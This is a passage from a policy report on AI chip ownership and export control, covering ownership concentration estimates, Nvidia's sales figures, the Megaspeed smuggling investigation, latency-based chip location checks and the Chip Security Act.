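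These measures protect a chatbot's users well, since nobody needs to read their conversations, but they protect trade secrets less well because the amount of computing is often the secret. Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally in tension. Integrated firms make the tension worse because no independent provider has their billing data, so an official who wants to check a report must look inside the company.

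Sastry and colleagues want legal limits, preferably in statute, on what the regulator can ask for and from whom. They also propose public consultation on rules, judicial review, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and public reports. These are good protections against an official who oversteps in a country with independent courts, but they do nothing for people in countries without such courts, whose governments could copy the registers without the safeguards. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse access obtained through cloud providers, and point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires citizens and companies to help the intelligence services.

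The American record also shows why a statute matters. The 2023 order imposed duties under the Defense Production Act and emergency powers over foreign transactions, and a new president revoked it in January 2025. Another president could also expand such duties by executive order.

The remaining danger depends mostly on how the government uses its position. A confidential list of large clusters and their owners gives officials fairly little power, and the safeguards can probably contain it. Requiring a license to train a model, or being able to switch off someone's chips, gives them a great deal. Howard's objection applies mainly to these stronger powers, and procedural safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it.

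### The facts in dispute

People can disagree about how much to trust a government even when they agree on everything else. Much of the disagreement, however, turns on facts:

1. How much of the world's AI compute do the largest owners have, and is their share rising or falling? A sustained fall would support the view that concentration is temporary.
2. How many chips pass through server makers, distributors and resellers, and does the chipmaker know who finally runs them?
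3. How many accelerators do large firms design for themselves, and how complete are the records of the outside companies that help make them?
4. Can outsiders learn enough about a self-built data center to catch a false report by its owner?
5. Have governments managed to enforce the conditions they attach to chip exports, including deals in the Gulf that run through US cloud companies?
6. What must the owners of large computing capacity report today, and who checks it?
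7. Can an operator or an official tell what a cluster is computing, even when the developer wants to disguise it?
8. Do the largest stocks of chips still belong to the developers of the most capable AI? If much smaller clusters can produce comparable systems, a government could know every large owner and still miss the developers it is most worried about.

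## How concentrated chip ownership is and where it is heading

The most detailed public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips dates from April 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and that all Chinese companies together hold just over 5%. The five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's published series still ended at 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes mainly from Nvidia's accounts.

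The Chinese figure covers only chips that Chinese companies bought openly. It excludes capacity they rent in foreign data centers and smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Adding the smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to between 7% and 13%. The hyperscalers' share would not change, because Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it assigns to them went to China. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, and an overseer who dealt only with the five largest owners would have no contact with those companies.

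### How Epoch AI arrives at its estimates

Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among owners. Custom chips are easy to assign, though not easy to count. Through 2025, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. It places Huawei's chips in a single Chinese category.

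Estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips are more indirect. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI assumes this includes what they buy through server makers. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among companies. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta in early 2025. Data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21%.

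Epoch AI then compared the result with the hyperscalers' capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen while Meta was rapidly building AI data centers. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. It also corrected for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at about half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than their spending suggests.

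CoreWeave publishes more about its machines, so the estimate for it is much tighter. It reported having 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. From that year's additions, Epoch AI calculated that each new GPU and the equipment around it drew 1,472 watts. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts, and Epoch AI converted the increase into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. Including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, the result is 852,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. Epoch AI also calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. A regulator could probably estimate any large owner's stock about as well from the same few numbers, if the owner had to report them truthfully.

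The 90% interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, but moving from one end to the other changes the five companies' combined share only from about 70% to 72%. An error in their share of Nvidia's sales would matter more, since Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's stock. Epoch AI's own publications differ by a few points. Its newsletter put the five companies' share of the world's compute at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. The exact level is uncertain, but both versions show an increase. The dataset also omits the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and including them would raise the five companies' share slightly.

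Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, without strict legal or financial criteria. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the machines. Epoch AI counts those chips as Oracle's. That is sensible for research, but a government serving an order on the site would need to know which legal entity holds what.

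### What the index means for an overseer

The table applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to Epoch AI's rounded company figures. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, so the calculation assumes a total of 20 million. The Decoder reported a lower total of 15 million in early January 2026, probably because chipmakers had not yet published their sales for the last months of 2025.

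| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share | Running total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 42% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 54.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 66% | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 71% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | 75% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | 78% | 8 |

The squared shares add up to about 1,250, the index that eight owners of equal size would produce. The other 22% of the stock can add at most about 100 points if no remaining owner is larger than CoreWeave, which Epoch AI considers the likely sixth-largest. An index of 1,250 to 1,350 is well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market and close to Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud revenue.

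Competition authorities use the index to judge whether sellers could raise prices. A government that wants to track chips cares more about the combined share of the largest owners. Three companies own more than half the stock, and seven, all American, own 78%. Each additional company adds very little. The remaining owners include Chinese companies, dozens of neoclouds and firms such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for AI training in September 2025. A US agency would find this remaining 22% the hardest to track, partly because many of its owners are abroad.

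Google alone contributes half of the index, so the figure depends heavily on the TPU estimate. The index would fall if Google lost share to Microsoft, even though the government would still be dealing with the same companies.

### Nvidia's newer figures

Nvidia's sales in 2026, however, seem to show chip buying becoming less concentrated. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue, or 56%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A year earlier, their share was $35.1 billion of $51.2 billion, or 69%, according to Nvidia's August 2026 revenue table. Sales to everyone else almost tripled, from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion.

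Nvidia defines hyperscale customers as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. Its other group takes in AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. In August 2026 it moved one unnamed company from this second group to the hyperscale group, citing a change in the company's business model, and revised earlier quarters to match. The two versions of the table give quite different shares:

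| Period | Hyperscale share before the move | Hyperscale share after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | 47% | 52% |
| Year to January 2026 | 55% | 64% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 50% | 57% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | – | 55% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | – | 56% |

The drop from 69% to 56% is measured from the highest quarter in the revised series. The hyperscale share has risen since the year to January 2025. For the year to January 2026, the older version of the series agrees well with Epoch AI's estimate that the five hyperscalers accounted for just over 55% of Nvidia's data center revenue. This agreement is some reassurance about a method that relies so much on analysts.

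The unnamed company may be SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management put SpaceX at about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 and 3% in the quarter before. But if the two tables differ only by this company, subtracting one from the other gives $5.2 billion for that earlier quarter, or about 6% of Nvidia's revenue. Either Munster's figure is too low or the company isn't SpaceX. The same subtraction gives $8.4 billion for the quarter to January 2026, enough to change the hyperscale share by 13 percentage points. An apparent trend in these percentages may therefore depend on which version they come from.

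Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in May 2026 that the non-hyperscale group would "be larger over time", as Gizmodo reports. I/O Fund, an investment research firm, calculated after the July quarter that this group could overtake the hyperscalers within two quarters if both kept growing at their latest rates. In the next quarter, however, hyperscale sales grew by 23% and non-hyperscale sales by 18%, so the non-hyperscale share fell from 45.3% to 44.1%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

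### Why both trends can be right

Epoch AI estimates all the chips a company has accumulated, while Nvidia reports only its own sales for a single quarter. A hyperscaler that installs more chips it designed itself can therefore account for a smaller share of Nvidia's sales even as its share of all chips grows.

Suppose, for example, that in one year the hyperscalers add 80 units of compute from Nvidia chips and 20 from their own chips, while everyone else adds 60 from Nvidia. The next year, the hyperscalers again add 80 from Nvidia but 70 from their own chips, and everyone else adds 80 from Nvidia. The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales falls from 57% to 50%, but their share of all new compute rises from 63% to 65%.

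Whether the five hyperscalers' share of total compute rises or falls in 2026 depends on how much of the new compute comes from Nvidia. Suppose they get 56% of Nvidia's new chips and every chip from other designers. Their share then holds at 71% if Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of new compute, since 0.66 × 56% + 0.34 × 100% is about 71%. If Nvidia supplies more than that, their share falls. This assumption overstates the hyperscalers' share of new chips, because Huawei's chips go to Chinese companies and the 56% includes the company that Nvidia moved. Nvidia's accounts don't cover other designers' chips, and Epoch AI's ownership series ends too early to help, so we don't know which way the hyperscalers' total share is moving in 2026.

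A low estimate of the five companies' share at the end of 2026 leaves out custom chips and assumes that the companies get only half of all new compute. They would then hold about 60% of the world's stock of compute if it doubles during the year, or 57% if it triples. Their real share is probably higher, because Google and Amazon make so many chips of their own.

The hyperscalers are still buying from Nvidia. Amazon's cloud division plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs despite its large custom chip program, CIO Dive reports. Epoch AI counts one Nvidia Blackwell chip as roughly 2.5 H100s, so 2 million Blackwell chips would have about twice the computing power of Amazon's entire stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia, which has an interest in forecasting high spending, said on its August 2026 earnings call that it expected the five largest hyperscalers to make capital investments of nearly $800 billion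 in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

### Neoclouds, state-backed buyers and AI developers

Neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia compute that Epoch AI cannot assign to a named company. They vary widely in size. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. The hyperscalers Meta and Microsoft rent chips from neoclouds. A government that asked hyperscalers only what they own would miss that capacity, but it could also ask what they rent.

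Nvidia invests directly in these smaller clouds, known as neoclouds, to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating its market, according to Epoch AI. By October 2026, Nvidia also had $32 billion in agreements with neoclouds that let it share in their rental income above a guaranteed minimum, according to Tom's Hardware. Libnanews adds that these agreements may shrink or lapse if a neocloud fails to raise money or get its equipment running. Demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so the split in ownership between hyperscalers and others partly reflects whom Nvidia chooses to supply. If Nvidia stopped supporting the neoclouds, or if they could no longer borrow, ownership could quickly become more concentrated again.

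State-backed buyers overlap with the neoclouds. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's marketing term for computing projects meant to strengthen the AI capabilities or independence of a country other than the United States. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, a larger share than Epoch AI attributes to Meta. Nvidia has said the demand comes mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Governments usually promote the projects, but companies own the machines. The combined revenue from sovereign projects and regional neoclouds tripled in the year to July 2026, according to I/O Fund. This growth leaves Washington with more foreign owners to deal with and gives the governments behind the projects a large owner within their own jurisdiction.

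Developers of advanced AI have also begun to buy chips. xAI was long the exception among independent developers because it owned most of the chips it used. Its two Colossus data centers near Memphis had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, although outside investors own part of the second.

Anthropic is moving in the same direction. In late 2025 and early 2026, it ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom, Google's design partner. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production if analysts' forecasts hold. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, more computing power than Oracle had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has so far counted every TPU as Google's but plans to revisit that rule.

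Purchases on this scale would lower the concentration index, but they would create less work for an overseer than one would expect from the index. If Anthropic took 5% of the world's compute from the hyperscalers, a government would have one more large company to deal with, compared with 50 more companies if small neoclouds took the same share.

OpenAI is harder to classify. Its largest new commitment in Nvidia's accounts is the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Nvidia has provided $105 billion in credit support for the campus. A campus lease does not establish who buys the chips inside. Their owner could be OpenAI, a cloud company or a joint venture with outside investors, and a regulator would have to see the contracts to find out.

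## Server makers, distributors and resellers between chipmaker and user

Estimates of who owns AI chips usually begin with the chipmakers' sales, but many of Nvidia's direct customers never run the chips they buy. In the quarter to October 2026, three direct customers that Nvidia did not name accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of its revenue, according to Libnanews. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, so the largest paid Nvidia about $16 billion and the other two nearly $13 billion each. Any of the three could be a server builder that assembles machines for other companies, an integrator, or a cloud company that runs the machines itself.

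The shares are also a poor guide to how concentrated the users are. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia's accounts listed three direct customers at 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). The fall from 44% to 36% could mean that more companies are getting chips, but a change of supplier would have the same effect. Suppose two cloud companies, each accounting for 10% of Nvidia's revenue, order all their machines from one server builder. Nvidia's accounts then show one direct customer at 20%. If one of the two switches to another builder, the accounts show two direct customers at 10% each, although the same companies run the same chips. Nvidia's sales to a single builder can also cover machines for hundreds of small buyers.

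### What each company knows about the next buyer

The number of companies between the chipmaker and the user depends mostly on who the user is. A hyperscaler can order machines built to its own design from an ODM, which ships them to the hyperscaler's data center. Both companies know where the machines are going, and Nvidia can usually find out. A small cloud company is more likely to buy a standard machine from a branded server maker, perhaps through a distributor and a local reseller.

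| Company | Usual customer | What it normally knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manufacturer or ODM | Nvidia, or a cloud company that supplied the design | The order, the specification and the delivery address | Who uses the machines after delivery |
| Branded server maker (OEM) | Businesses, cloud companies and distributors | Serial numbers, repair requests and the end user the buyer names | Whether the named end user is the real one |
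| Distributor | Resellers and integrators | The reseller's orders and payments | The reseller's own customers |
| Reseller | A company that says it will use the machines | The company's stated purpose and delivery address | Whether the company sells the machines on |
| Lessor or cloud company | Tenants who use the machines remotely | Accounts, bills and hours of use | Who controls the tenant, and what the tenant computes |

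An official tracing chips through a long chain of sellers may not learn who the user is, even if every seller answers truthfully. The server maker names the distributor, and the distributor names the reseller. If these companies are in different countries, the official needs a different government's help at almost every step.

Comparing sellers' records with buyers' records works well for a few large owners, but it is less useful when chips pass through resellers and other intermediaries. Each sale in the chain really took place, so the records agree even if the last company on paper secretly ships the machines somewhere else. To find such a diversion, somebody has to check whether the machines are still where that company said it would put them.

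### Megaspeed, a large buyer under investigation

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power and describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner. It took its present name in 2023 after a change of ownership. Between then and November 2025, its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Hyperscalers spent about $4.6 billion a week with Nvidia in the quarter to October 2026.

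US officials suspect that restricted chips went from Megaspeed to China. The case developed as follows:

- 2024: The Commerce Department opened an investigation after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026).
- February 2025: Singapore's police and customs service began their own investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers.
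- May 2025: Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Agents from BIS, the export control agency, visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed its chief executive.
- Late 2025: The Justice Department took over the case, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
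- 23 November 2026: BIS filed a rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its list of organizations that US exporters may supply only with a license.

The buyer was large enough for officials to notice early, but they were slower to get the facts and slower still to act on them. At least four months passed between the start of the investigation and the request for Nvidia's records, which a central register of chips would already have contained. Another 17 months passed between the visit and the Entity List entry.

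In those 17 months, Nvidia's "no sell" list was the main known barrier to further purchases. A chipmaker's list controls its own sales, but it covers a distributor's servers only if the distributor applies it too. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet RedState, cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. McGuire also asks whether Nvidia's list covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The joint statement does not address either point. According to the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce. Lau and colleagues report that a Commerce spokesman told the New York Times the department had followed proper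 procedure.

The Entity List entry is much broader than Nvidia's list. Anyone supplying the seven companies with goods, software or technology subject to US export rules needs a license, which BIS will deny by default. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that shipments already in transit could proceed if they arrived within 30 days. The entry will make spare parts harder to get, but it doesn't switch off or recover machines that Megaspeed already has.

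### What the authorities have found so far

By late November 2026, no authority had publicly established that Megaspeed's chips reached China. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the Entity List rule refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. The rule also does not identify any chips or recipients. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company.

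Singapore's police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed offenses over the possibly inaccurate declarations, citing the limited information they had received from the United States and other countries. The police gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

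Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it said it had hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs and independently check its compliance with export rules. But it has not disclosed how many GPUs it owns or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The Chinese technology company Alibaba owns Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the seven listed companies. Apex lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its business as collateral, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

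The loan shows that a lender can have an interest in chips without appearing on any sales record. A register that listed only legal owners would have missed Alibaba's connection to Speedmatrix, although that connection does not prove that Alibaba received or used any of the chips.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the route the servers took. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that companies under investigation bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singapore market. The police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, and it has required one to export advanced US chips only since July 2025, so Malaysian officials had no import permits to help them trace the servers and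 no export permits for anything that left before that month.

Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs in November 2026 to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that the hardware had left Malaysia. But the ministry said it had never cleared either company and that its visits to data centers were routine monitoring. An inspector who visits a data center learns little unless he can compare the servers' serial numbers with a list of what should be there.

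### The 917 servers and the US prosecutions

Singapore's prosecutors have brought charges in another case, involving much smaller purchases. They say that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The average transaction was about 22 servers. If each server held eight accelerators, a common design, the total was about 7,300 chips.

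In July 2026, prosecutors charged Aperia International and three other companies with making false claims when they bought servers. In November they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. They allege that his companies had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal conduct by Aperia International. Shi faces up to ten years in prison on each charge, and his next hearing is due on 4 January 2027. The case now involves five people and six companies. The prosecutors have not shown publicly that the servers reached China.

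The alleged offense is a false claim to a seller. A server maker that asks its buyer for the end user's name has done a basic customer check, but the check works only if the buyer answers truthfully. If the seller also had to confirm a few months later that the servers were at the stated address, the buyer would have to keep up the lie for longer.

Since President Trump took office in January 2025, the US Justice Department has charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. None of the 17 is known to have been charged in connection with Megaspeed. Some have not been convicted, so the total is better evidence of what prosecutors suspect than of how much hardware crossed the border.

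### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and the published estimates differ widely. The table compares four of them with the 14.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* repeats the 140,000 figure in support of new legislation, and that figure lies within CNAS's range. For estimates given in chips, the last column counts each chip as one H100.

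| Estimate | Period | Chips smuggled into China | Compared with the five hyperscalers' stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Under 0.1% to a few percent |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2024 | 140,000 | 1% |
| Scher and colleagues | Up to late 2025 | 100,000 to 1 million | 0.7% to 7% |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 2% to 11% |

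The lowest figure is probably too low. The Action Fund values the 140,000 chips in its estimate at $5 billion to $7 billion, roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. If even $2 billion of the smuggling alleged in the US cases took place, it involved at least 40,000 chips at those prices, although not necessarily in 2024.

Smuggled chips add little to the world's stock but could add a lot to China's. Chinese companies openly held about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from about a third of that amount to one and a half times as much. At the upper end, most of the country's domestic AI compute would be smuggled, so the uncertainty matters to officials trying to deny China advanced computing power.

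At the same prices, Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports would amount to roughly 90,000 to 130,000 chips, similar to the Action Fund's estimate for all smuggling in 2024. But nobody has shown how many of these chips, if any, left the declared sites, so adding them to the total would be a mistake.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Investigators in all three countries could settle much of the Megaspeed case if they could determine the chips' locations remotely. The main technical proposal for doing this relies on measuring the time a signal takes to travel.

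A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. Modern GPUs already have remote attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity and configuration to a distant computer. The Action Fund therefore argues that the check needs only a software update, and notes that working prototypes run on H100s.

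Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can't be farther from the server than

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometers.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server that contacted it. The chip is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

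How useful that limit is depends on where the server is. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. The same reply to a server in Taipei would rule out very little, because the Chinese coast is less than 300 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

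The Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometers). For a single server to do that, the exchange must take less than 0.8 milliseconds, and every extra tenth of a millisecond adds 10 kilometers to the radius. Servers would have to be close to most data centers, and chips would have to reply very quickly. It is much easier to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China.

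A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Suppose the smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia that forwards each question to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. The answer takes at least 26 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore, so it fails a 10-millisecond test. The smuggler could pass by extracting the chip's secret key and using the computer in Malaysia to sign the answers, so how well the method works against a determined smuggler depends on how well the chip protects its key.

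A late reply is much weaker evidence than a quick one, because the chip may be in China or in the right building behind a slow connection. A missing reply is also ambiguous. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of a million exported chips are offline for repairs at any moment, 10,000 legitimately held chips will not reply. If a smuggler disconnects his chips from the internet, inspectors can't tell them apart from those under repair until someone visits the sites. The check can still save inspectors a lot of work by clearing the chips that reply on time.

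A location check also doesn't show who controls or uses a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes mandatory tracking, points out that a chip in a Singapore server could belong to a regional Google or Microsoft cloud or to a Chinese shell company. If Megaspeed's servers never left Malaysia, they would all pass the check even if all its customers were Chinese. The Commerce Department addressed such customers with a rule on remote access in November 2026, but enforcing it requires customer records as well as location data.

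### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. Under the Chip Security Act, as Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg describes it, the Commerce Department would have to make tracking a condition for exporting advanced AI chips. Sellers could use a mechanism that reports a chip's location or one that monitors inventories, as long as it can stop diversion to countries such as China. As originally introduced in 2025, the bill also required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with its mechanism. This duty would apply to companies with permission to re-export chips or transfer them within a country, so it would cover some intermediaries as well as the chipmaker.

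Opponents first object that the tracking mechanism would itself be a security vulnerability. The same chips go into American hospitals, military systems and power networks, so a hacker who exploited the tracking software could locate those chips or perhaps disable them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year, and the government eventually abandoned it.

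Supporters reply that location software needs no access to the data on a chip and can't change how the chip runs. Under the bill text that the Action Fund quotes, the law must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. Opponents worry more about what later laws might require. The 2025 Senate version directed the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to modify illegally acquired chips. A later Congress could act on such a study, since the clause about kill switches doesn't bind future laws.

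The two sides also disagree about whether tracking would work. Industry groups called it untested and wanted companies to validate it at global scale before any law required it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at global scale before deploying it, and points out that Nvidia itself described software-based verification as "technically feasible to develop". The supporters are more convincing on feasibility, at least for country-level checks. Their opponents are right that a machine's own report of its location is easy to fake, but checks based on signal delay are harder to evade.

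The Action Fund, which supports the law, replies that the software would not be a secret back door because the chip's owner would control it. That would reassure an honest owner, but it would also let a smuggler who owns a chip turn the software off. The law would then depend on someone treating a chip that stops reporting as a warning and following it up.

That task would fall mainly to companies. In the Action Fund's account, they would receive the location data and alert the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits government surveillance but relies on firms that earn money from every sale. The Action Fund quotes former White House adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Random government checks of the companies' data would reduce this conflict of interest without giving officials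 a live feed.

Some data centers have no outside connection for security reasons, so they could not answer a remote server. The version of the bill that the Action Fund describes would let them comply through on-site audits or inventories. It would also let a company headquartered in the United States certify that it keeps the chips under its secure control. An American hyperscaler could therefore probably vouch for the chips in its own foreign data centers, and most of the tracking would fall on foreign clouds and smaller buyers. That division makes sense if diversion happens mainly among those buyers, but it leaves the government relying on the hyperscalers' own certifications.

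The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that extra components and power use would slow AI work and push foreign buyers toward Chinese chips. A software-only check would avoid most of the hardware cost. The Action Fund instead expects tracking to help trade, because Washington can allow more exports to countries it now considers risky if sellers can show where the chips are. Both predictions depend on how foreign buyers feel about an American tracking requirement, and neither group offers much evidence on that.

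By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the administration could press for changes.

### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia announced its own measures before Congress acted. On 17 November 2026 its board set up a standing committee to oversee national security and export control, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026). On 30 November the company said it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had earlier said such tracking might not be feasible.

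The requirement would be useful in a case like Megaspeed's, where a cloud company openly says it owns a large fleet and the dispute is about where the fleet is. Nvidia can make the software a condition of future supply, which matters to a company that wants to keep growing. The requirement is less useful against a trading company that buys 22 servers from a reseller and doesn't intend to run them. Such a company may never deal with Nvidia or present itself as a cloud. To reach it, Nvidia would have to make its server makers and distributors pass the condition on to every buyer, and refuse to supply any server maker or distributor that didn't.

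### Whether the leak is outside the large buyers

The known smuggling cases all involve companies other than the five hyperscalers, which fits Epoch AI's view that most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds. A hyperscaler that smuggled chips could also lose access to chips worth far more than anything it earned from smuggling. But other cases may have gone undetected, and Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that no hyperscaler chips went to China, so the estimates aren't evidence of this. Hyperscalers can also serve restricted customers remotely by renting out chips that stay in place.

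Some buyers outside the five largest are still large. Megaspeed's imports suggest a fleet between a tenth and a sixth the size of CoreWeave's, if its chips were comparable to H100s. A government that required reports from the largest few dozen buyers would probably have covered Megaspeed. Reports from even a few hundred companies might not have covered the 917 servers in Singapore, and officials would have needed rules for resellers or checks on the chips themselves.

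Even Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling is about a ninth of the hyperscalers' stock, so smuggling barely affects a count of who has most of the world's compute. It matters far more to a government trying to keep China from training advanced models. How much it matters depends on whether the chips end up together. The 300,000 H100-equivalents at the bottom of Epoch AI's range could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days if they shared the work perfectly. If 100 owners had 3,000 each, any one of them would need more than a year to complete the same run. None of the public estimates shows how the smuggled chips are distributed within China.

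## Chips that large firms design for themselves

Google's TPUs rarely pass through the distributors and resellers that make Nvidia's chips hard to track, so few are likely to go missing in transit. But until 2026 Google kept all of its TPUs, so there were no outside buyers who could help count them. Custom chips are too common for an overseer to leave out. TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that servers built around them would make up 27.8% of the AI server market in 2026.

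### The main programs

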